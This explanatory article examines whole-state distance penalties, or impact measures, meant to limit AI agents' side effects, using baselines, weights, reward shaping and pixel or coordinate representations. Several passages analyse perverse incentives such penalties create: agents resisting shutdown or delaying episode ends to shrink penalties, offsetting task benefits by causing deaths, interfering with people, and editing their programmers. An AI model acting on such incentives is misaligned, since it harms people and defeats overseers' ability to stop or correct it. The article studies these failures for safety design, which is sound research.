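# Penalising how far an AI moves the world: whole-state distance in raw and learned representations

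## What is a whole-state distance penalty, and why use one?

A whole-state distance penalty is a term that a designer adds to the objective of an AI agent, a system that chooses actions to collect reward. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the state of the world that the agent brings about and a baseline state, such as the starting state or the state that would exist had the agent done nothing. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, in whatever variables the designer or the model uses. The designer does not single out any of those variables for protection, so a change in any of them can increase the penalty.

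AI safety researchers proposed these penalties to limit side effects, which are changes an agent causes that are not mentioned in its task. The penalties have several names, including "impact measure", "impact regulariser" and "low-impact AI". The same names are also used for penalties on other quantities, such as a loss in the agent's ability to reach other states or goals.

### The trouble with lists

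*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because its objective doesn't include the vase and going round takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to anticipate and penalise every such accident. An agent that optimises hard will disrupt whatever its objective leaves out, even for a tiny gain on the task.

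Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by dividing a reward into two parts. One part concerns the task, and designers get it roughly right because they were thinking about the task. The other part concerns how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever the task is, and it has to cover everything else that might happen. Lindner and colleagues relate this second part to the frame problem of classical AI, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

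Lists of forbidden effects also become inadequate as an AI grows more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a designer who appends "and don't kill anyone" to a goal, then finds that a more powerful system also needs clauses about imprisonment, lost happiness and lost liberty. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from a wiki that covered AI alignment, similarly argues that any blacklist fails when the AI becomes able to affect things that the list's writers never considered.

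The proposed answer is to penalise all change and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes that the task needs. This assumes that the world is already roughly as people want it. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, since they push the environment away from a status quo that may reflect what people want. Lindner and colleagues argue similarly that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the missing part of the reward. The assumption is plausible for a living room and much less so for a place in bad shape. Even where it holds, the penalty applies to improvements as well as damage. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, it would discourage an industrial system from sequestering carbon dioxide, even if the system discovered a costless way to do so alongside its other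 work.

Suppose a household robot must carry a box across a room with a vase, a curtain moving in a draught, some dust and changing daylight. By the time it finishes, almost every number in a detailed description of the room will have changed.

| Change in the room | Would it happen with the robot idle? | Would a person mind? |
|---|---|---|
| The box stands on the far side | No | No, this is the task |
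| The vase lies in pieces | No | Yes |
| The curtain hangs in new folds | Yes, though in other folds | No |
| Dust has risen and settled elsewhere | In part; the robot stirs up more | No |
| The daylight is dimmer | Yes, and to the same degree | No |

The broken vase is the only one of these changes that a person would mind. The new folds, the dust and the daylight are irrelevant variation, meaning change in the state that no affected person would care about. A penalty on all change has to deal with the middle column and the right-hand column by different means. The baseline can remove changes that the robot did not cause, but not changes that it caused and nobody minds, such as the extra dust. Whether those are penalised depends on how the designer writes the state down and measures distance.

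### The formula and its parts

Researchers usually set the problem up as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

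The penalty enters as a second term:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(φ(s), φ(s′))

Here s is the state that the agent's action leads to and s′ is the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) introduced the distinction between the baseline and the measure of deviation in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They pointed out that a designer can choose the two independently and that each choice brings its own bad incentives.

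The representation φ is the form in which the designer writes down the state before measuring distance. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, treat it as a set of functions that each turn the state into one number, so φ(s) is a long list of numbers. These might be pixel brightnesses, coordinates in metres, database entries or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained network produces from an observation. The AI can change anything φ omits without penalty. If φ kept only the position and condition of the vase, the penalty would again amount to a list of protected variables, with the vase as the only item.

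The metric d turns two such lists into a single distance. One common metric adds up the absolute differences, and another takes the largest single difference. If a thousand specks of dust each move one centimetre, the first gives a distance of ten metres, the same as if the vase had moved ten metres, while the second gives one centimetre. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that such penalties may be very sensitive to the choice of representation and metric, which together could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

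The penalty weight λ sets how much distance counts against task reward. The penalty discourages change without banning it, and Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to show why. A rule against all irreversible change would forbid breaking the eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. Under a penalty, that reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

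Suppose the robot gets 9.5 points for delivering the box by the short route through the vase and 9 points for going round it. The penalty is λ per unit of distance, applied once at the end, with an idle robot as the baseline. Moving the box adds 1 unit of distance, and breaking the vase adds 2 more. The short route then scores 9.5 − 3λ, the detour scores 9 − λ and standing still scores 0. The detour is the best choice for any λ between 0.25 and 9, so the designer doesn't have to choose λ precisely.

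Now suppose that dust and curtain folds add another 50 units whenever the robot moves at all. The short route scores 9.5 − 53λ and the detour 9 − 51λ. The detour still beats the short route only when λ exceeds 0.25, but then both score below zero and the robot does best by standing still. Below about 0.18 it breaks the vase, above that it does nothing, and no value of λ makes it take the detour. The vase still adds its 2 units, but the irrelevant variation adds so much to both routes that any λ high enough to protect the vase also prevents all useful work.

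The same problem arises when tuning λ in practice. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on Armstrong and Levinstein, note that the useful range of λ can be very small and hard to find safely. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to work, but with a fixed step size this can jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. λ also has to convert units, because a metre of displacement and a point of task reward may not be on comparable scales. A designer who finds λ unintuitive can think of it as a cap on distance, since the best policy under a given λ is also the best policy under some corresponding cap.

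### Which state to compare with

The starting-state baseline sets s′ to the agent's initial state at every step. It needs no predictions, and it works well where the agent is the only source of change. Elsewhere, it also penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. For example, as the daylight in a room changes over the afternoon, a robot's penalty rises whether or not it has touched anything. This gives the robot a reason to draw the curtain and switch on a lamp to keep the light at its starting level.

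The inaction baseline sets s′ to the state that would exist by now if the agent had taken the null action, the action that counts as doing nothing, at every step since the start. The change in daylight doesn't add to the penalty, because the sun goes down in both cases. To predict the state of the untouched room, the agent needs a simulator or a world model, a learned model that predicts how the state changes after each action. The weakness of this baseline is that the agent is still penalised for the results of the task. The box is on the far side of the room and in the baseline it is not, so a robot penalised at every step may gain by carrying the box back once it has collected its reward.

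The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues take from work by Turner and others, branches off later. It is the state that would exist if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then taken the null action. The agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it. However, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the robot nudges the vase towards the edge of a shelf and the vase falls five steps later, the fall adds no distance because it happens whether or not the robot acts in that last step. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent idle, and comparing the two. At the step when the robot nudges the vase, these futures differ because the vase falls in only one of them.

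Naiff and Goel also describe a variant that penalises the change in distance. The penalty at each step is γ times the new distance, minus the old distance. Discounting these penalties and summing them over a run of T steps cancels the intermediate terms. If the run starts at its baseline, only γᵀ times the final distance remains. This variant therefore penalises the robot only for how far the room ends up from the baseline, regardless of how much the robot disturbed along the way.

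Both inaction baselines rely on a null action, but doing nothing is not always harmless. Amodei and colleagues observe that suddenly stopping is far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which would probably crash if its controller did nothing. The penalty would then measure distance from the crash. A designer can replace the null action with a mediocre policy known to be safe, but someone has to write that policy, and Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

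### Early history, and the hope behind it

In the blog post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) proposed a numerical measure of impact that a designer could put into an AI's motivation, and asked readers for help with the details. He wanted such a measure because an AI with little impact would leave people time to correct their errors. In his set-up, one AI writes the source code of a second and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The penalty compares the futures that the first AI expects if the code gets through with those it expects if the code does not. The goal is capped, so the AI gains from each paperclip up to a thousand and from none after that. A commenter explained that the cap matters because an AI that can always do nothing, and can gain at most 1 from its goal, will never accept an expected penalty greater than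 1.

Armstrong could not compare the two sets of futures world by world, because any exact world either contains the second AI or does not, so it has almost no probability in one of the sets. He suggested grouping similar worlds together, which is called coarse-graining. Another commenter immediately objected that a large penalty over the whole world would lead an AI to exert enormous power to keep the world at its baseline.

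Armstrong and Levinstein developed the proposal into a paper dated 2015, which later work cites as 2017. They wrote the objective as U = u − μR, where u represents the task, R represents impact and μ plays the role of λ. Their baseline was the world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna credited this paper with introducing the comparison with inaction, though the erased source code of 2012 already served much the same purpose.

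Of these early texts, Arbital comes closest to a distance over the whole state. The page starts with how far every atom is expected to move from where it would have been under the null action. But any fixed choice of variables can fail, because an AI that concludes there are no atoms, only quarks, would compute an impact of zero. The page therefore calls for a distance between outcomes that makes sense in any model of the world the AI might adopt, from chess moves to quantum fields. The penalty would be proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's policy and the outcome of doing nothing. Nobody could supply such a distance, and most of the page lists ways an agent that had one might still misbehave.

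*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduced the idea to a wider machine-learning audience in 2016 under the name "impact regulariser". Amodei and colleagues called plain distance from the starting state "very naive" and suggested comparing with a passive policy as a slightly more sophisticated approach. They also suggested learning the penalty across many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals but should both avoid knocking over furniture.

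The approach was always attractive because "change little" might be simpler to specify than "do nothing bad". Arbital states the hope that having fewer side effects "has a simple core and is learnable by a manageable amount of training". What counts as bad or important depends on human values, which are complicated and can be badly distorted by small errors, but the size of a change might not depend on them. According to the page, success could be either a definition that survives years of attempts to break it or an AI that learns to make low-impact plans even though nobody can write the definition down. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called the research "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that the agent may not do exactly what people want, but it can at least avoid turning everything into paperclips.

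The hope is weakest where a measure must distinguish large, harmless changes from large, harmful ones. Arbital's example is an AI told to paint all cars pink. It is fine for people to notice the colour, but not for the paint to consist of self-replicating machines that spread. A designer who separates the two by asking which consequences are acceptable is relying on human values again, and loses the simplicity that made low impact appealing. Krakovna doubted that any measure could be both free of human values and useful. She cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether anyone had a use for that particular water. She tentatively thought that a measure based on human preferences could still be worth having, because a separate low-impact term would make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

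## How does the penalty change what an agent does?

A designer can penalise an agent for distance from a baseline in two ways. A running penalty applies to the full distance at every step. A change penalty applies only to the increase in distance since the previous step, and restores reward when the distance decreases.

Suppose the household robot moves a chair out of its way, then a table, and then delivers the box and puts the furniture back. The chair adds 3 units of distance, the table 2 and the box 1. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the two penalties come to very different totals:

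| Situation | Distance | Running penalty | Change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair moved aside | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Table moved aside as well | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Box delivered, furniture back in place | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Total | | 9 | 1 |

The general formula in Lindner and colleagues, which covers most published proposals, applies a penalty at every step. The robot's penalty grows by 3 for each extra step the chair stays out of place, so it has a reason to keep disturbances short and to delay them. Lasting changes build up very large penalties. With γ = 0.99, a broken vase penalised at 2 units per step adds about 200 over an unlimited run, counted from the moment it breaks.

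The change penalty does not depend on how long a change lasts. The robot could empty the whole room and refill it without being penalised, even if someone needed a chair in the meantime.

### Why only the final distance counts

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, a workshop paper, studied a change penalty for agents that discount their rewards. They call it a distance-impact penalty. It is the variant already mentioned from Naiff and Goel, with a charge at each step of

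γ · d(next state) − d(current state)

where d is the distance from the baseline at that moment. The factor γ makes the charges cancel. Write d₀ for the initial distance, d₁ for the distance after one step, and so on. The agent discounts each later charge by another factor of γ, so over three steps it pays

(γd₁ − d₀) + γ(γd₂ − d₁) + γ²(γd₃ − d₂)

In the expanded sum, γd₁ and γ²d₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only γ³d₃ − d₀. A longer run adds more pairs that cancel, so the total over T steps is γᵀ times the final distance, minus the initial distance. With γ = 0.9, the distances 0, 3, 5 and 1 give charges of 2.7, 1.5 and −4.1. After discounting, these add up to 2.7 + 1.35 − 3.321 = 0.729, which is 0.9³ × 1.

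The penalty is a number added to each step's reward, so it works with model-free algorithms, which learn the value of actions from experience without learning to predict the world. An inaction baseline would still need some prediction. Griffin and colleagues also prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a designer's error in the penalty to leave the optimal policy unchanged, and they give error bounds for optimal policies.

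Errors in the measured distance at intermediate states cancel in the total, so only the error in the final distance affects a policy's score. If that error is never more than e, no policy's score is wrong by more than λe, and the policy that looks best falls short of the true best by at most 2λe. Griffin and colleagues report that in a range of grid worlds (small environments made of squares), the penalty prevented side effects while letting the agent complete its task. But grid worlds have few variables, so there is little irrelevant variation to make e large.

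The cancellation only requires that each step's penalty subtract the same distance that the previous step's penalty added. This holds for an inaction baseline, even though that baseline moves over time. It also holds for a stepwise inaction baseline, but the result is useless because the final distance would measure only the effect of the last action. A robot that broke the vase and then stood still for one step would receive no penalty overall.

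### A theorem under which the penalty should do nothing

The same formula appeared in 1999 with a different aim, in work on reward shaping. Reward shaping means adding rewards to help an agent learn faster, for example by rewarding progress towards a goal. This can backfire. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) recounts that early users found agents returning again and again to an area that gave a bonus, because leaving it carried no penalty.

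Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer chooses any potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can make the agent choose badly, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

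If Φ is −λ times the distance from the baseline, this bonus is exactly the penalty of Griffin and colleagues. The theorem therefore implies that the penalty cannot change what the agent should do in a run that never ends. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and the penalty shrinks with it if the distance has a maximum. A robot that works indefinitely would eventually regain all the reward it lost by breaking the vase.

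The penalty can change the optimal policy only if the run ends and the final distance still counts. Grześ gives the example of an agent choosing between two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first exit is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. The initial potential doesn't change the optimal policy because the agent's actions can't affect it.

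This is a bug for anyone who uses shaping to speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each potential at the next transition. The last state has no next transition, so its potential is never subtracted. The standard fix is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) instead leaves the final term in to make learning faster, and relies on a later stage of training to recover the optimal policy.

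A distance penalty affects what the agent does only through its final term, and the standard fix would remove that term. If the final distance in the furniture example were set to 0, the last penalty would be −5 instead of −4, and the total would be 0 regardless of the condition in which the robot left the room.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the guarantee for potentials that stay fixed over time. If a network learns the distance and changes during training, the penalty subtracted when the agent leaves a state may no longer match the penalty added when it entered, and the total may depend on more than the final distance.

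### Harm after the end, and a reason to delay it

A penalty based only on the final distance does not include harm that happens after the run. If the robot leaves the vase on the edge of a shelf and the vase falls an hour later, the penalty counts the few centimetres the vase moved but not the breakage.

A designer can correct for this with the same simulated futures that catch delayed harm during a run. Lindner and colleagues criticise using such simulations in the middle of a task, because an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the simulation makes it idle from then on. The objection is weaker at the end of a run, when the agent actually stops. But the designer still has to decide how far ahead to simulate, and the penalty misses any harm beyond that point.

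Discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay the end of the run. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty for a final distance of 3 is 2.7 if the run ends after 10 steps, 1.1 after 100 and 0.02 after 500. While the distance stays at 3, the penalty at each step is 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, which is a small reward for waiting. An agent that has broken something can therefore gain by delaying, or by stopping people from switching it off. Fixing the run length or setting γ = 1 removes this incentive. A running penalty tends to have the opposite effect, because each further step spent away from the baseline adds to the total, so the agent gains by ending the run early.

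*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, weights the penalties in another way. It rewards an agent for remaining able to complete other tasks later. In Naiff and Goel's formulation, this term has full weight at the final state and a weight of 1 − γ at every other state. With γ = 1 it therefore counts only at the end, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out.

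If these weights were applied to distance, the agent would receive a small part of the penalty at every step and the rest at the end. A change of size d that happens at step k and lasts until the end would then add γᵏd to the total penalty, however long the run. The agent could still reduce its penalty by making the change later, but not by prolonging the run afterwards.

### Interference

Interference means stopping changes that people or natural processes would otherwise make. It is mainly a problem with the starting-state baseline. A post for the Future of Life Institute gives the example of people eating food. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that must keep its starting state reachable has a reason to prevent it.

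In *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, DeepMind researchers tested whether penalties led agents to interfere in a grid world called Sushi. Two penalties based on what the agent could still reach or achieve led to interference when they used the starting-state baseline, but not when they used an inaction or stepwise inaction baseline. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state, also caused no interference, but only because the agent could never return. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and in effect penalised movement.

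A distance over the whole state creates the same incentive. Suppose that someone eating a meal would add 4 units of distance, and that the robot can hide the food instead, which adds 1 unit and reduces its task reward by half a point. Hiding the food reduces the penalty by 3λ, so the robot gains overall whenever λ is above about 0.17. Increasing λ makes this worse, because preventing the meal then avoids a larger penalty.

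An inaction baseline avoids this case, since the person would have eaten anyway. But the agent can still have a reason to interfere with people, because their reactions to what it does count as distance. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they behave exactly as they would have if it had done nothing.

### Offsetting, and when undoing is wanted

Offsetting means undoing effects that the agent itself caused, which can include the benefits of its task. In Arbital's example, an AI has the task of curing cancer. The cure lowers the global death rate, one of many quantities the AI models, so the AI causes enough other deaths to return the annual figure to its baseline.

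In the grid-world version, a vase sits on a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off before it reaches the end and breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so a saved vase counts as a deviation. The agent can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation. Under a change penalty, if a whole vase is 2 units away from a broken one, the agent loses 2λ for saving the vase and regains 2λ for letting it break.

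In the DeepMind tests, discounted penalties produced this behaviour with the inaction baseline but not with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues could also prevent it under the inaction baseline by removing the discounting and penalising only the loss of access to states. Taking the vase off the belt then incurs no penalty, because the agent can always put it back.

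That solution doesn't work with a plain distance, because the distance is the same in both directions. The blog post *Worrying about the Vase* points out that such a metric penalises an agent as much for preventing a vase from breaking as for breaking it.

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting under a running penalty, but it leaves a change penalty with almost nothing to penalise. A designer using a change penalty must therefore choose between the starting-state baseline, which encourages interference, and the inaction baseline, which encourages offsetting.

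One reply is that people often want an agent to undo things. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example from Krakovna and colleagues in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. Under a stepwise inaction baseline that simulates the future, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards saves the vase but doesn't remove that penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

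Lindner and colleagues distinguish these cases by how the change relates to the task. People want the door closed again after the shopping because opening it was only a means to that task, but they want the vase to stay rescued because rescuing it was the purpose of the task. Naiff and Goel add that reversing a recent change is usually harmless, but people may have made decisions based on an older one. An agent that reverses the older change takes no account of the harm this could do to them.

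The distinction is clear in these examples but hard to build into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that undoing the task loses reward. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of those states. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that is still collecting reward has a reason to resist shutdown.

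For tasks that have a goal state, Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent would not be allowed to undo the consequences of the goal but could undo anything else. A designer would need such a graph of the agent's surroundings. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

A simpler option for tasks with occasional rewards is to reset the baseline each time the agent earns one. Carrying the box back would then increase the distance from the baseline. However, if the robot broke a vase before earning the reward, the broken vase would become part of the new baseline and stop counting as damage.

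### Inaction

Under an inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing has a distance of zero, which is why too high a λ keeps the robot standing still. The penalty favours doing nothing even when that allows harm. Suppose a lamp is about to fall off a table. In the baseline the lamp breaks, so letting it fall adds no penalty, while catching it counts as a deviation. Unless the task reward depends on the lamp, the penalty discourages the robot from saving it, just as it discourages the robot from interfering with somebody's dinner.

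### Choosing the penalty weight

The appropriate value of λ depends on how the designer applies the distance penalty. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, the penalty applied once and the robot took the detour for any λ between 0.25 and 9. If the designer penalised the same distances at each of 100 steps, without discounting, the range would be 0.0025 to 0.09. Lindner and colleagues quote Turner and others, who suggest thinking of λ as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified. This interpretation is helpful, but it doesn't give a specific value for λ.

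If the task reward is bounded, like the capped paperclip goal in Armstrong's 2012 proposal, the designer can use λ to limit expected impact before knowing what plans the AI might find. Armstrong and Levinstein later write the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where μ plays the role of λ. If the task utility u is at most 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected impact R exceeds 1/μ. Without a cap, the reward for making enough paperclips can outweigh the penalty under any fixed μ, as long as the plan's impact grows more slowly than its reward.

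The limit sets how much impact the AI will accept, but it doesn't show whether the AI can do the task within that limit. The usual way to find out is to start with a high penalty weight and lower it. This works only if the agent does nothing at first, as it does with an inaction baseline. With the starting-state baseline, a high weight can instead make the agent work hard to stop everybody else from changing anything.

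Naiff and Goel doubt that this search is safe even with a correct measure of impact. The search works only if there is a range between "safe and ineffective" and "harmful and effective", and that range may be narrow or unstable.

In the robot and vase example, the range of λ that makes the robot take the detour can be very narrow. Suppose that dust and curtain folds add 30 units of distance whenever the robot moves. The detour scores 9 − 31λ and the short route through the vase scores 9.5 − 33λ, so the robot takes the detour only when λ is between 0.25 and about 0.29. A designer who starts at 10 and keeps halving λ will try 0.3125, where the robot stands still, and then 0.15625, where it moves for the first time and breaks the vase. Reducing λ in smaller steps would find the range in this case, but with more than 35 units of irrelevant variation, no value of λ makes the robot take the detour.

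A designer may also lower the penalty weight below the safe range without noticing. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that its overseers do not. The designer would then see a useful agent causing no obvious harm, and settle on a weight that is already too low.

Experiments suggest the trade-off is also a problem in practice. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found that penalties almost always reduced performance on a set of grid worlds, and that no single weight was clearly best. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* later tested a range of weights on one of the SafeLife tasks, and every agent got a worse combined score than one that did nothing.

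Naiff and Goel suggest borrowing from economics the idea of weighing return against risk. An agent would avoid high-impact actions whose value is low or very uncertain, such as restraining a person it believes might commit a crime. This requires a separate estimate of value, which the distance penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Changing the weight λ also cannot correct a distance that ranks outcomes in the wrong order. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases five tonnes of oxygen. At any positive λ, the controller chooses the toxic reaction, unless λ is so high that it shuts the plant down.

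## What gets counted as harm when the state is raw pixels, coordinates or records?

The controller of the chemical plant releases toxic waste because its designer measured waste by mass, so one tonne of poison counts as less waste than five tonnes of oxygen. Whole-state distances have the same weakness because the designer hasn't specified which changes matter, and the size of each change depends entirely on the state representation and the metric.

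### Pixels

Suppose the household robot's designer fixes a camera in a corner of the room and uses its image as the state. The image is greyscale and measures 84 by 84 pixels, a common size for agents that learn to play video games, so the state is a list of 7,056 brightness levels, each between 0 and 255. The designer uses Euclidean distance, which squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

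If the daylight shifts every pixel by 5 levels, about 2% of the range, the distance is √(7,056 × 5²) = 84 × 5 = 420. If the vase breaks, 36 pixels change by 60 levels each, half becoming lighter and half darker, and the distance is √(36 × 60²) = 6 × 60 = 360.

Under the starting-state baseline, a robot that goes round the vase slowly while the light changes incurs a penalty of 420λ, and one that breaks the vase straight away incurs only 360λ. The inaction baseline removes the penalty for changes in sunlight, but the robot is still penalised if it changes the light itself, for instance by opening a curtain to see the vase. If opening the curtain and breaking the vase lead to the same task reward, then for any positive λ the robot scores higher by breaking the vase.

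Other metrics give very different results for the same two images:

| Metric | Daylight shifts | Vase breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels that changed | 7,056 | 36 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 35,280 | 2,160 |
| Euclidean distance | 420 | 360 |
| Largest single change | 5 | 60 |

The last three metrics all raise the size of each change to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. The sum of absolute changes has p = 1, Euclidean distance has p = 2, and as p grows the result approaches the largest single change. The daylight affects 196 times as many pixels as the vase does, but the vase changes each of its pixels 12 times as much. The daylight therefore counts for more when 12ᵖ is less than 196, which means p is below about 2.12. A designer who happened to use cubes instead of squares would get the order right, but not if the vase stood further from the camera and covered only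 4 pixels.

Using the largest single change as the distance ignores all smaller changes. When the robot moves a dark box across a pale floor, some pixels may change by 100 levels. The distance is then 100 whether or not the robot also breaks the vase. A glint that changes one pixel by 61 levels would also count for more than the broken vase.

Preprocessing the images can also change which distance is larger. Dividing every brightness level by 255 doesn't, because it shrinks both distances by the same factor, although λ must then be 255 times as large to have the same effect. Cropping the image to the 42 by 42 pixels around the vase reduces the daylight's distance to 210 and leaves the vase's at 360. Subtracting the average brightness from each image reduces the daylight's distance to zero and leaves the vase's at 360, but the robot could then dim the lights evenly while somebody was reading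 and incur no penalty.

A list of pixels also leaves out which objects the pixels belong to and how far those objects have moved. Suppose the curtain fills 20 by 20 pixels and has light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide, that differ by 100 levels. A draught that shifts it sideways by one pixel changes all 400 pixels by 100 levels, a distance of 2,000. If the draught shifts it by two pixels, the stripes line up again and the distance falls almost to zero. People would hardly notice either change. Learned embeddings are one attempt to bring distance closer to human judgements of image similarity.

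### Physical coordinates

Recording the positions of objects solves the problem with the stripes, because moving a curtain twice as far doubles the distance. But a full description of a room also includes temperatures, pressures and speeds, and a designer who adds these together has to choose units. Suppose a vase falls one metre and the room warms by half a degree. In metres and degrees, the fall counts for 1 and the warming for 0.5. If the designer switches from metres to kilometres, the fall counts for only 0.001, so the warming counts 500 times as much as the fall.

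A designer can remove units by dividing each variable by the amount it usually varies. This makes even a small change to a normally steady variable add a lot to the distance. If a wall clock usually stays within a tenth of a millimetre of its place, nudging it by a centimetre would count as 100 times its usual variation. But a child who normally wanders all over the house could end up in the street and add little to the distance.

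Physics offers natural weights, such as mass, but they don't match what people care about. Naiff and Goel report an argument by Stuart Armstrong that they call the orbit imbalance problem. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly to one side, and that within a billion years this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

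The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, and all living people together about 5 × 10¹¹ kg. If the distance is mass multiplied by displacement, moving the Earth by one metre counts for about a million times as much as carrying everybody to the opposite side of the planet. Killing people need not move them at all. An AI with this penalty would therefore have a reason to correct the Earth's orbit even if the correction killed everyone.

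Naiff and Goel use the example to argue that dropping atoms from the state and keeping only large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, would not fix the problem. The variables that cause it describe planets, so they would remain in the state. A designer could ignore effects more than a century away, but that cut-off would be based on what people care about, not on physics.

Some variables that nobody values for their own sake should still be kept in the state. Naiff and Goel point out that people would regard the disappearance of the Moon as a huge impact because of its effects on other things they care about, so including the Moon in the state could help protect those things. But a change in such a variable can be either a warning of harm or completely unimportant, and the distance is the same in both cases.

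Describing the world atom by atom makes the problem worse, because unimportant variables vastly outnumber important ones. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 2.5 × 10²⁷ atoms of air, roughly 80 times as many as the 3 × 10²⁵ or so in a one-kilogram glass vase. If the metric adds up how far every atom has moved, opening a door could easily count for as much as dropping the vase by a metre, because it only has to shift the air by just over a centimetre on average. The designer could weight the vase's atoms more heavily, but this would bring back the list of protected objects that the penalty was supposed to replace.

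Anything an AI does or fails to do leaves particles in a different arrangement, and the differences grow over time. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low impact and conclude that a measure should count only "important" impact. In their example, it hardly matters if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, but it matters a great deal if the AI escapes and eliminates humanity.

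### What the agent cannot perceive

Victoria Krakovna has ranked "irrelevant factors" as her greatest concern about impact measures. She expects that in the real world these measures would mostly capture things like heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. The same problem would affect some measures that do not use distance. If a designer penalised changes in how well an agent could achieve a set of random goals, most of those goals would concern particular arrangements of air molecules.

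Krakovna's partial answer is also that an agent that cannot perceive air molecules cannot include them in its description of the state. Rooms that differ only in where the molecules are then look identical to it, as they do to people. The designer gets a coarser state without having to list what to leave out.

Restricting an agent's perception to human level can hide things people care about. Krakovna gives the example of poisonous gas in a room. If a robot causes a leak that its sensors can't detect, the distance doesn't change, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to avoid or repair the leak. She therefore doubts that designers should impose this restriction. A gas sensor would solve this problem, but it might also respond to cooking fumes and cleaning sprays, adding irrelevant variation.

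Limited perception also doesn't filter out irrelevant changes that are easy to see. The robot's camera cannot detect a single molecule of air, but it does record the daylight and the curtain, and these outweighed the vase.

Krakovna thinks irrelevant factors would be difficult to filter out automatically, but she doesn't think this rules out impact measures, as long as building one is still easier than building a system that learns human values in general. She suggested testing them on Atari games to find out how serious the problem is outside grid worlds.

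### Extra cost and wrong order

Irrelevant variation has very different consequences depending on whether it adds the same amount to the penalty for every action except standing still or adds more for some actions than for others.

The dust and curtain folds in the earlier examples added a penalty of the first kind. They made it more attractive to stand still but didn't change how the two routes compared.

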